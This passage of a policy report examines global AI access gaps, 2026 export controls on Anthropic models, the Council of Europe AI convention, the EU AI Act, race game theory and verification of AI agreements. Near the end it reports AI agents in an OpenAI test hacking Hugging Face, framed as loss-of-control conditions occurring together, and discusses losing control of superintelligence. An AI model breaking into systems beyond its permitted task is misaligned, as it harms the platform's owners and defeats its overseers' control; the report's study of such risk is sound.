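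According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026), 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South used AI in the first quarter of 2026. The United Arab Emirates had the highest share, at 70.1%, while the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, ranked 21st, at 31.3%.

People need electricity, an internet connection and a device to use AI, and nearly four billion lack these basics, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Language matters too. Even after adjusting for income and internet access, Microsoft found lower AI use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text for training models.

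None of these figures measures benefits directly. A person who opens a chatbot counts as a user whether or not it helps. The UN panel describes a clearer benefit in India, where AI has helped screen over 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening saved thousands of patients' sight because an existing care network made sure they got treatment, and the same software would achieve little in a district without eye doctors.

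### Whether the gaps have narrowed

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment in the United States as a multiple of China's | Nearly 9 (2023) | About 23 (2025) | Stanford's AI Index |
| World AI computing power owned by five American companies | 63% (early 2024) | 71% (end of 2025) | Epoch AI |
| Notable AI models, United States and China | 61 and 15 (2023) | 59 and 35 (2025) | Stanford's AI Index for 2023; United Nations for 2025 |
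| Use of generative AI, Global North minus Global South | 9.8 percentage points (first half of 2025) | 12.1 points (early 2026) | Microsoft |

The only gap that has narrowed is the one in notable models between the two leading countries. The rest of the world produced just 13 such models in 2025. The five companies in the table are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI's figures for them are based on ownership, so they include data centres the companies run abroad.

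The trend in use is less clear. Microsoft's series doesn't go back to 2023, when far fewer people anywhere used these products. The gap in percentage points has grown since early 2025, but use in the North was about 1.8 times that in the South in both the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The two groups seem to be growing at a similar rate from different starting points, though Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) describes the divide as widening.

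A country's share of AI resources can also fall while the amount it has grows substantially. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a country that kept its share would have about 11 times as much computing power after two years. People in poorer countries can do far more with AI than they could in 2023, even though the leading countries have pulled further ahead in chips and money.

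Diplomacy probably contributed little to this. Prices fell as companies competed for customers. According to Stanford's index, using a model about as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) in November 2022 and 7 cents by October 2024. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others also published model weights for their own commercial reasons. Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in Asia to models that handle Asian languages better.

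The sums diplomats raised were also tiny compared with private investment. At the 2025 rate, private investors in the United States put $100 million into AI about every three hours and would match the UN's $3 billion target in less than four days. A small fund can still do good if it pays for things the market neglects, such as language data. But nobody appears to have published evidence that the G20 commitment or either UN resolution measurably increased access.

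Governments have shared computing power mainly within their own borders. India gives developers access to 38,000 AI processors through a public portal and plans to add over 20,000 more. Dennis and colleagues list only American, British and European public research schemes, and warn that such schemes could reinforce inequality between countries.

Without deliberate sharing, the gaps in AI's benefits may start to show in national incomes. In a report covered by Reuters' *AI could increase divide between rich and poor states, UN report warns* (2025), the UN Development Programme warned of a possible "great divergence" between countries. The programme's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific expected AI to increase inequality between countries after 50 years of convergence. This is a forecast, and cheap AI could also help poorer countries catch up by giving them expertise they can't otherwise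 afford.

### When wider access is dangerous

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could withdraw access to AI models. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were now under export controls, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The order covered all foreigners, including those working for American companies. The next day Anthropic suspended both models for all customers. On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

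The government had a serious reason to worry, because Mythos was apparently very good at hacking. But the same ability helps defenders find flaws in computer systems before attackers do, and defenders abroad lost access, as did foreign AI safety institutes. Chatham House argued that this left the United States no better prepared for a global crisis caused by AI, since it weakened the evidence and cooperation governments would need. Keeping a dangerous model within one country is therefore not always the safe choice, at least when the danger can cross borders.

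Open weights avoid the risk of a sudden cut-off, but they make misuse harder to stop. In the UN panel's comparison, the developer of a closed model has the most ability to prevent misuse, though still not enough, and outsiders have no control. With open weights, a country can keep sensitive data at home and adapt the model to its needs, and the developer can't take the model away. But users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can neither see this nor intervene. Once open models become capable enough to help someone attack a power grid, the developer's lack of control, which makes these models attractive to poorer countries, also makes them dangerous.

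Poorer countries may be harmed by the misuse of AI as well as by too little access to it. The panel considers them disproportionately vulnerable because they have less capacity to limit the damage. Current models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Safeguards designed elsewhere may miss local crimes, such as a scam in East Africa that uses mobile payments and a local language.

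The conflict is less severe for the other things a country might share. Teaching nurses to use a diagnostic tool or paying for internet cables adds very little to the risk of a catastrophe. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk measures like these, including digital infrastructure and AI applications for development goals, while governments negotiate over the rest. Computing power falls in between, because a small allocation for adapting a model to a local language is harmless but a very large one could help train another frontier model.

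### Who wants what

Many developing countries want to build and control AI as well as use it. The African initiative refers to "Africa-centric sovereign AI capabilities". The UN panel argues that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI but lose control over its standards and safeguards. It also argues that building AI now takes so much money, energy and talent that countries may have to form coalitions. But developing countries have different needs. India and Saudi Arabia can build large data centres, while many African governments first need reliable electricity.

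The US government mostly treats sharing AI's benefits as trade. An executive order of July 2025 created a programme to sell allies ready-made packages of American chips, models and software. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on an AI Opportunity Partnership, which Tanner and colleagues describe as aligning them on a pro-growth approach. The Star reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told G20 guests at Chapel Hill that "we want more growth and innovation around the world".

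Foreign buyers get products quickly this way, but the order against Anthropic undermined the sales pitch. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the government's willingness to cut off foreign access to its best models showed that decision makers no longer cared about the strategy. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, Kerry (2026) also saw a conflict between the order and the export programme, at a time when other countries were seeking more independence in AI.

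China presents open models as its contribution. Jiang Chenghua, its vice-minister of commerce, told the Chapel Hill meeting that open source was an effective way to close the divide, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). China also has a practical reason to give away model weights instead of chips, which it is short of. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Open models also win users for Chinese companies and make it harder for American companies to charge high prices. The models are still just as useful to a developer in Jakarta, who can keep a downloaded copy even if Chinese policy changes.

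A fourth position, popular among AI governance researchers, is to share advanced AI with countries that accept safety rules. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would pool money from member states, buy or build advanced systems, and distribute them to places the market serves badly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses sharing AI resources as a way to get countries without frontier AI to join a safety treaty, an exchange similar to the one the nuclear non-proliferation treaty is based on. It also describes a certification scheme in which states that meet agreed standards would restrict trade in AI products with states that do not.

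Supporters of conditional access can argue that it makes sharing AI an incentive to behave safely rather than a danger, and that rich countries are more likely to pay for sharing that also protects them. Dennis and colleagues think access could encourage countries to follow safety standards, but they warn that a powerful country could also use it to force weaker ones to adopt policies against their interests. The poorest countries would be the least able to refuse, although they are the least likely to build a dangerous model.

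Competition would weaken the bargain too. A government has little reason to accept inspections in return for an American model if it can download a Chinese one that is nearly as good. The offer would have to include something scarce, such as large amounts of computing power, or the United States and China would have to apply the same conditions. China's restraint would also matter most to the United States, but China already has its own frontier laboratories.

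Conditional access also depends on the supplier keeping its commitments. In early June 2026, after weeks of negotiations, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos. The EU had broken no promise, but it lost that access within days because of an order from the US government.

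## Which international rules on AI are legally binding

Nearly everything governments have agreed on AI since 2023 is a political commitment that is not legally binding. For example, the US government could use its export control laws to cut the EU off from Anthropic's Mythos model because the promises to share AI's benefits had no legal force. The two main exceptions are a treaty negotiated at the Council of Europe, which is not yet in force, and the EU's AI Act, which is the law of one region but also applies to foreign companies that sell there.

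### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, separate from the EU and best known for the European Court of Human Rights. On 17 May 2024 its Committee of Ministers adopted a framework convention on AI, meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2024) opened it for signature that September. Eleven non-members joined the negotiations, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Argentina and Mexico, but China and India did not.

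According to the Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, 20 countries and the EU had signed the convention by late October 2026. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. Signing shows that a government accepts the text and may join later, but the treaty's duties bind only governments that have ratified it, and only once it is in force. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. It therefore cannot be in force on 6 December 2026. If the four remaining ratifications all came in December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027.

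Four G20 countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan) and the EU have signed. Argentina, Australia and Mexico helped negotiate the text but are not on the list of signatories, although the G20 compliance analysts credited Argentina with signing it.

### What the treaty would require

The convention places its duties on governments. Each party must adopt or maintain measures to protect human rights and democratic processes from harmful uses of AI, and to provide for transparency, accountability, equality and privacy. People must be able to complain to an authority if an AI system seriously affects their rights.

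Article 16 comes closest to a safety rule. It requires parties to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These include testing systems before their first use, "where appropriate". Parties must also consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium. The article has no threshold for dangerous capabilities and no separate category for frontier models. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon would threaten the right to life, so a lawyer could argue that Article 16 covers it. But the dangers listed in the Council of Europe's official commentary (2024) are mainly discrimination, damage to democracy and repression by governments.

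Parties have much freedom over how they treat private companies. They must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies working for those authorities. For all other companies, they need only "address risks and impacts", and each party declares whether it will apply the convention's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures". According to the commentary, those measures can be voluntary. Norway and the EU chose direct application, the EU through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. A committee of the Council's parliamentary assembly (PACE) regretted that the draft did not treat public bodies and companies equally.

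Three exclusions matter for frontier AI. The treaty does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, whoever carries them out, although other international law still applies. Finally, the treaty exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights.

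The parties would review each other through a conference of their representatives. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty, but its recommendations are not binding. Parties that disagree must seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means, and there is no court to decide the matter if they fail. Each party must also have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. This may prove the stronger check, because the body must have real powers and staff.

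Much of this looseness was deliberate. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to a 2020 feasibility study, which favoured broad principles because detailed rules might be premature, deter states from joining and obstruct innovation. She also compares the published drafts and finds that the negotiators weakened protection, notably by deciding to regulate companies only indirectly. The negotiators settled contentious points in confidential sessions, so the public documents do not show which governments asked for these changes.

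Stoyanova thinks abstract duties can still be strong, because the parties must keep AI consistent with human rights law and courts have long experience of turning general rights into specific demands. This is reasonable for surveillance or automated welfare decisions, where a victim can sue, but it helps less with a catastrophic risk that has not yet harmed anyone.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in all 27 EU countries. It also applies to companies outside the EU that place AI on its market or whose systems produce output that people in the EU use, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites earlier research that counts such "extraterritorial domestic regulations" among six ways of governing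 AI across borders.

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for model developers cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly what this report calls frontier models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change this threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*. It can also designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risks.

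A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, that is 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵, more than twice the threshold. A compute threshold is easy to check but measures danger poorly, because developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing power.

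Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) lists the main duties. Developers must evaluate their models with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level", report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from attack. According to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, they can use an approved code of practice to show compliance until official technical standards exist.

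The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. It can demand information, test a model, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until a year later, so there is little record of enforcement so far.

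### What the 2026 amendment changed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main change delayed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), many of these duties will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and others will start in 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Lawmakers explained in the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

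The amendment also softened the duty to train staff about AI, reduced paperwork for smaller firms, and banned systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mentions no change to the duties for frontier models in its summary of the final law. Your AI Reference's *EU AI Act omnibus political agreement*, an unsigned page about the provisional deal in May, says the core duties for general-purpose models stayed the same.

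Frontier companies may face closer supervision than before. According to a European Parliament summary, the AI Office now has sole authority over AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, except in some sectors with their own regulators. If one company makes both a model and the chatbot that runs on it, the AI Office will usually supervise both. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates this power from 2 August 2026.

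### A frontier model from California

Suppose a company in California trains a model with 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, lets its own engineers use it for six months, and then sells access worldwide, including in the EU.

The G20's New Delhi paragraph on AI imposes no legal duty on companies, because it contains only promises by the leaders. The Bletchley Declaration imposes none either. In it, governments encouraged companies to be open about their safety plans, but companies are not legally required to comply.

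The G7's Hiroshima code directly addresses AI companies and covers testing before and after release, but it is voluntary, so a company can ignore it. If a company tells customers that it follows the code and does not, American regulators could treat the claim as deceptive advertising. The duty not to deceive comes from American consumer law, not from the code.

The convention does not bind the United States today, and it would place no direct duty on the company even if Congress and the president agreed to join. The research exemption would normally cover training. If the company tried the unfinished model on real job applicants, the exemption might not apply, since a biased result could violate their rights. The six months of internal use are harder to classify because the convention does not define when a system is "made available for use". After release, the US government would have to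 address the model's risks, but it could try to meet that duty by pointing to voluntary commitments. Other parties could complain at the conference, which could then make a recommendation. If the company sold the same model to the US armed forces, the convention would not cover that use.

Under the EU Act, a company has to consider its legal duties during training. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the compute threshold or learning that its model will pass it. A recital in the text published by the Future of Life Institute notes that developers allocate computing power in advance, so they should be able to tell beforehand that a model will pass the threshold. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The most sensible reading is that the duties can apply during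 training when the company intends to sell the model in the EU. The Commission's 2025 guidelines support this reading, since they count the main training run as the beginning of a model's life.

Internal use is the largest gap, because the frontier duties apply only if a company places its model on the EU market. In another recital, lawmakers exempted some models used purely for internal processes but added that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Californian company plans to sell its model in the EU, so it probably could not rely on that exemption for its six months of internal use. But a company that kept its strongest model in California to speed up its own research, and never offered it or anything built on it in Europe, would probably have no duties under the EU rules, even if thieves could steal the model or its engineers could lose control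 of it. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to report to the state on catastrophic risks from internal use, but other governments cannot invoke it because it is state law.

Once the company sells access in the EU, all the frontier duties apply and the AI Office can enforce them. The Office cannot stop training in California, and the company can escape the duties by leaving the European market, though that would be expensive. A company usually trains one main model for all its markets, so safety testing done for the EU can also protect customers elsewhere. That protection is accidental, because a risk that affected only people in Kenya would not be a risk "at Union level". A cyberattack or an engineered disease, however, would be unlikely to stay in one country.

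| Text | Legal duty on the company | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 New Delhi paragraph | None | Low | Low | None |
| Hiroshima code | None | Low | Medium: 11 points and a list of dangers | Low: the OECD publishes reports but does not check them |
| Bletchley Declaration | None | Low | Low, though clearer about the dangers | None |
| Council of Europe convention | None directly; governments must act | None yet; high for parties once in force | Low to medium | Low: a conference that can only recommend |
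| EU AI Act | Yes, if it places the model on the EU market | High | Medium to high: a numerical threshold, but general duties | High: the AI Office and the EU's courts |

### The same model from China

The G20 and Bletchley texts work the same way for a company in Hangzhou, since China accepted both. China does not take part in the Hiroshima code. It would need an invitation to join the convention, because it is outside the Council of Europe and did not help negotiate the text. That invitation can come only after the treaty enters into force and if every party consents.

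The EU Act applies equally to the Chinese company and the Californian one, but the AI Office may find it harder to enforce against the Chinese company. Many Chinese developers publish their model weights. Releasing weights for free can still count as placing a model on the market, and the Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover those with systemic risk. The Office could order the company to withdraw the model, but copies would already be on thousands of computers. The Office would also struggle to collect a fine from a company with no offices, customers or bank accounts in Europe. China's rules on generative AI are binding, but they apply to services offered to the public in China and mostly do not cover research.

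### What a legal reading leaves out

The binding rules on AI owe much to non-binding texts. In its commentary on the convention, the Council of Europe lists the OECD's AI principles and the Hiroshima code among the texts its negotiators took into account, and the Bletchley Declaration among those that inspired them. These mentions are weak evidence by themselves, because diplomats often acknowledge one another's work. The definition of an AI system is better evidence. The drafters took it from the OECD's non-binding definition, as revised in November 2023, partly to harmonise terms between countries. Stoyanova notes that it matches the definition in the EU Act. That definition determines which systems the Act covers.

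Neither of the commentary's lists includes the 2023 New Delhi declaration. The G20's AI principles came largely from the OECD's, which the convention also drew on, but there is no sign that the declaration's paragraph on AI influenced the convention.

The AI treaty may also matter to countries that never ratify it. The European Court of Human Rights regularly consults other treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, which already binds all 46 Council members. Stoyanova argues that the AI treaty's principles could guide the Court in this way. The Court could then use them in a case against Türkiye, a G20 member that has not signed the AI treaty. The treaty could not affect the United States or China in this way, because neither is under the Court's jurisdiction.

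## Why states have stopped at declarations

No treaty in force limits what the United States or China may do with frontier AI. There are four common explanations. States may fear holding back while their rivals do not. They may be unable to verify each other's compliance. They may have to negotiate in forums where any member can block a text. Some governments may also doubt that the danger justifies international rules. More than one explanation can be true, but they point to different remedies. Inspections, for example, would help states that distrust each other, but would not persuade a government that doubts the danger.

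### Rivalry

The rivalry explanation assumes that the state that leads in AI gains power over the others and that safety work slows a developer down. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the rivalry as U = m₁ − ψm₂, where U is a state's security, m₁ its own AI capability, m₂ its rival's, and ψ a positive number for the intensity of the rivalry. Safety does not appear in the formula, so pausing always makes a state less secure if its rival does not pause too. The danger of being overtaken is also more immediate than the danger from a badly controlled AI.

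If this explanation is right, we should expect states to promise most where they give up no capability, and to keep restricting each other's technology while they talk. The United States and China have done both. Their promise about nuclear weapons required neither to give up any capability, and the United States tightened its chip controls days before the Shenzhen meeting.

Rivals have limited their weapons before. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* concludes that arms control is possible in tense times as well as calmer ones. But Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful agreements are impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order while China and Russia want to overturn it. However, the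 Soviet Union also wanted to overturn that order, and it signed several such agreements with the United States.

### The race as a game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models the rivalry as a simple game. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race and neglect safety or to hold back and develop AGI more carefully. Exactly one country develops AGI first and receives A, while the other receives B. A country that holds back while the other races wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country races, both suffer harm c, which represents accidents, misuse, war or loss of control.

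Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter. If both hold back, each has an even chance of winning and expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If only one races, it expects 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, minus the cost, and the other expects 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4, minus the cost. If both race, each expects 6 minus the cost.

| | Payoffs if the cost is 1 | Payoffs if the cost is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each |
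| Only one races | 7 for the racer, 3 for the other | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 5 each | 2 each |

When the cost is 1, a country does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if the other holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 5, though they would each get 6 if both held back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 4, a country that expects the other to hold back does better to hold back too, since it gets 6 instead of 4. A country that expects the other to race still does better to race, since it gets 2 instead of 0. Mutual restraint is stable in this case, but only if each side expects it of the other. Game theorists call this a coordination game or a stag hunt.

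The game changes when the cost, c, exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is what a country gains by racing against one that holds back (here, 2). Above that point, a country should hold back if it thinks the other will do so with probability greater than 2/c. It needs to be more than 50% sure when the cost is 4, but only more than 20% sure when the cost is 10. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) makes the same point about superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The worse a race would be, the less certain a state has to be that its rival will hold back, so inspections can be far from perfect.

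A shared fear of losing control moves the two countries from one game to the other by making the race seem more harmful. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND paper by Root (2026), also finds that accumulating catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation. How afraid governments would have to be depends on how much they want to win. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence, and it becomes stable once the probability of disaster exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm of disaster. The threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the harm and the value are equal.

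When the cost is 1, verification has to let a country catch a cheat early enough to respond. Seeing that the other country is holding back isn't enough, because racing against it still pays 7. Suppose a country catches a cheat in time with probability d and then catches up completely, so that the cheat gets 5 instead of 7. Cheating then pays 7 − 2d on average, which is less than the 6 from holding back if d is above one half. When the cost is 4, neither country wants to cheat on a partner that is holding back, so verification only has to reassure each country that the other is doing so.

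Katzke and Futerman use an example to show how much reassurance can matter. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. An agreement with enough inspection to lower the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10% would reverse that decision.

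### Where the game misleads

The numbers in the table are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones. The model also assumes that both governments see the same danger. One worried government is not enough to prevent a race. If one country thinks the cost is 1 and the other thinks it is 4, the less worried country will race regardless, and the more worried one will do best to race too.

Each state also contains many players. Companies make many of the decisions, and a company or a politician may gain from winning while everyone shares the risk. Countries also choose repeatedly, and when Abraham and colleagues model this, they find that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because both sides then have more to gain from a long period of careful progress. Cooperation could therefore become harder as AGI gets closer, unless fear grows faster than this incentive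 shrinks.

Countries also differ in strength. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes this in a model where a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. In this model, a mutual pause is stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, assuming evenly matched states, a winner who takes everything and little technological uncertainty. Under the same assumptions, a state would pause regardless of its rival only once losing control is about 8.9 times as bad as winning is good. If one state is ahead, it may prefer to pause while the weaker one keeps racing, because the leader's caution is the weaker state's best chance to overtake.

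Roussel and colleagues think fear of losing control of AI is growing, which would make a moratorium more plausible. Two of them work with the Future of Life Institute, which called in October 2025 for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely. Their evidence that governments share the fear is weak. It includes the Bletchley Declaration and Biden's executive order on AI, but the United States has since rescinded the order and declined to sign the Paris statement.

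### Verification

If verification is the obstacle, governments would accept limits provided they could check each other without too much risk to their own security. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why the risk is often too great. An inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it helps the inspecting side attack. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War because it feared the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, the most successful limits were on large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

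This explanation predicts that states will mostly make agreements about things outsiders can see. AI is a hard case because it has both civilian and military uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) argues that such technology creates a dilemma, because states want to limit the weapons without losing the civilian benefits. Katzke and Futerman draw on this work to argue that control is most difficult when the uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widespread in the economy. They conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they are more hopeful about superintelligence, because building it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and no economy depends on it yet. There is less reason for hope when companies develop their most dangerous models and their main commercial products in the same data centres.

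Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in two. Inspectors have to check that a country's declared AI work is what it says it is, and that it has no undeclared data centres. The researchers describe six ways to do this:

- security features in the AI chips that record what the chips do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
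- sensors that measure such things as power use, to check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary spying

States could fairly soon start using verification methods that rely on people, though loyal and well-coached staff might defeat them. Technical methods will probably be possible to evade until engineers have built them and tried to defeat them. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify rules on work that uses thousands of chips for months. They also warn that an inspector might confirm that a model stayed below a computing limit without learning whether the limit made anyone safer.

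Chinese and Western researchers now do some of this work together. In November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues examined in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* what the United States and China could learn from past cooperation on verification and what its limits might be.

Verification can't be the whole explanation, because governments have also neglected promises that need little of it. The United States and China could name the officials who will answer their AI incident channel without admitting inspectors. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that technical solutions matter only once both sides are seriously open to a deal. Katzke and Futerman, who are optimistic about the technology, also consider political will the greater barrier.

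### Consensus rules

In the G20, the least willing member can limit what everyone else promises. If that is why states have stopped at declarations, declarations should get weaker as more governments join, and small groups should agree to much more. The AI summits' language about danger weakened as the number of signatories grew, which fits the first prediction.

The second prediction fails. The G7's few, fairly similar members produced a voluntary code. The United States and China, negotiating only with each other, have produced two lists and an interview. The G20's consensus rule also doesn't prevent ten of its members from signing a treaty among themselves. Natorski finds that governments still decide what goes on the agenda, what the text says and how to carry it out, even in AI forums where companies and civil society take part. Consensus rules therefore help explain the G20's vague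 wording, but not the lack of a treaty elsewhere.

### Disagreement about the danger

A government that sincerely doubts the danger would be expected to avoid binding rules both at home and abroad, and to change its mind when the harm becomes visible. The United States fits this pattern fairly well. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. A year later Trump brought together technology executives to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Between those two events, alarm over Mythos made Trump's government more willing to talk to China.

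Other governments disagree about priorities more than about facts. In their report for a Chinese-led organisation, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh say cooperation is difficult partly because countries are at different levels of development and partly because of export controls and zero-sum thinking. One would expect Beijing to complain about export controls, but the rivalry explanation also predicts that complaint.

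Doubts about the risk of losing control of AI have become harder to defend. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in a test by OpenAI hacked the platform Hugging Face. In September the UN's scientific panel concluded that several risk factors had combined to cause the breach, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control: an unintended goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory.

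Even governments that accept the danger of AI have not bound themselves internationally. Those at the Bletchley summit promised mainly to study it and meet again. Disagreement about the danger may explain why the United States resists a global regulator, but rivalry better explains why worried governments have still not limited their own AI laboratories.

### The nuclear precedent

People who want stronger AI rules often point to the regulation of nuclear weapons as a model. A candidate to lead the UN did so in September 2026, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

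In December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly an agency that would receive nuclear material from countries that had it and put it to peaceful use. Governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. It promoted nuclear energy and checked that countries did not use the help they received to make weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The countries that already had nuclear weapons kept them and promised to negotiate on disarmament.

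The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that rivalry alone does not prevent binding agreements, because the United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of it together in the middle of the Cold War. But the treaty restrained other countries and set no limit on the size of the two powers' own arsenals, which they first agreed to limit in 1972. A similar treaty on AI might stop dozens of countries that have no frontier laboratories from building dangerous models while leaving the United States and China free to race each other to build them.

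The history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also counts against the idea that states stop at declarations because they need consensus. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty by a vote, and when India refused to join, others went ahead without it. The history better supports the idea that verification matters, since inspectors could measure uranium and plutonium. Disagreement about the danger was also a smaller problem than it is with AI, because everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima.

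Most of this is harder with AI. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them in minutes, which is impossible with plutonium. Private companies own the leading AI models, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes. An AI model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software for a defender can also find it for an attacker, while a reactor and a bomb need different material and equipment. The nuclear bargain also took 15 years, and at that pace the process that began at Bletchley in 2023 would produce a treaty in 2038.

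AI may be easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, observes that many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the controlled nuclear goods he considers has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide. He acknowledges that this advantage will shrink if developers learn to build dangerous models with much less computing power.

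### The financial precedent

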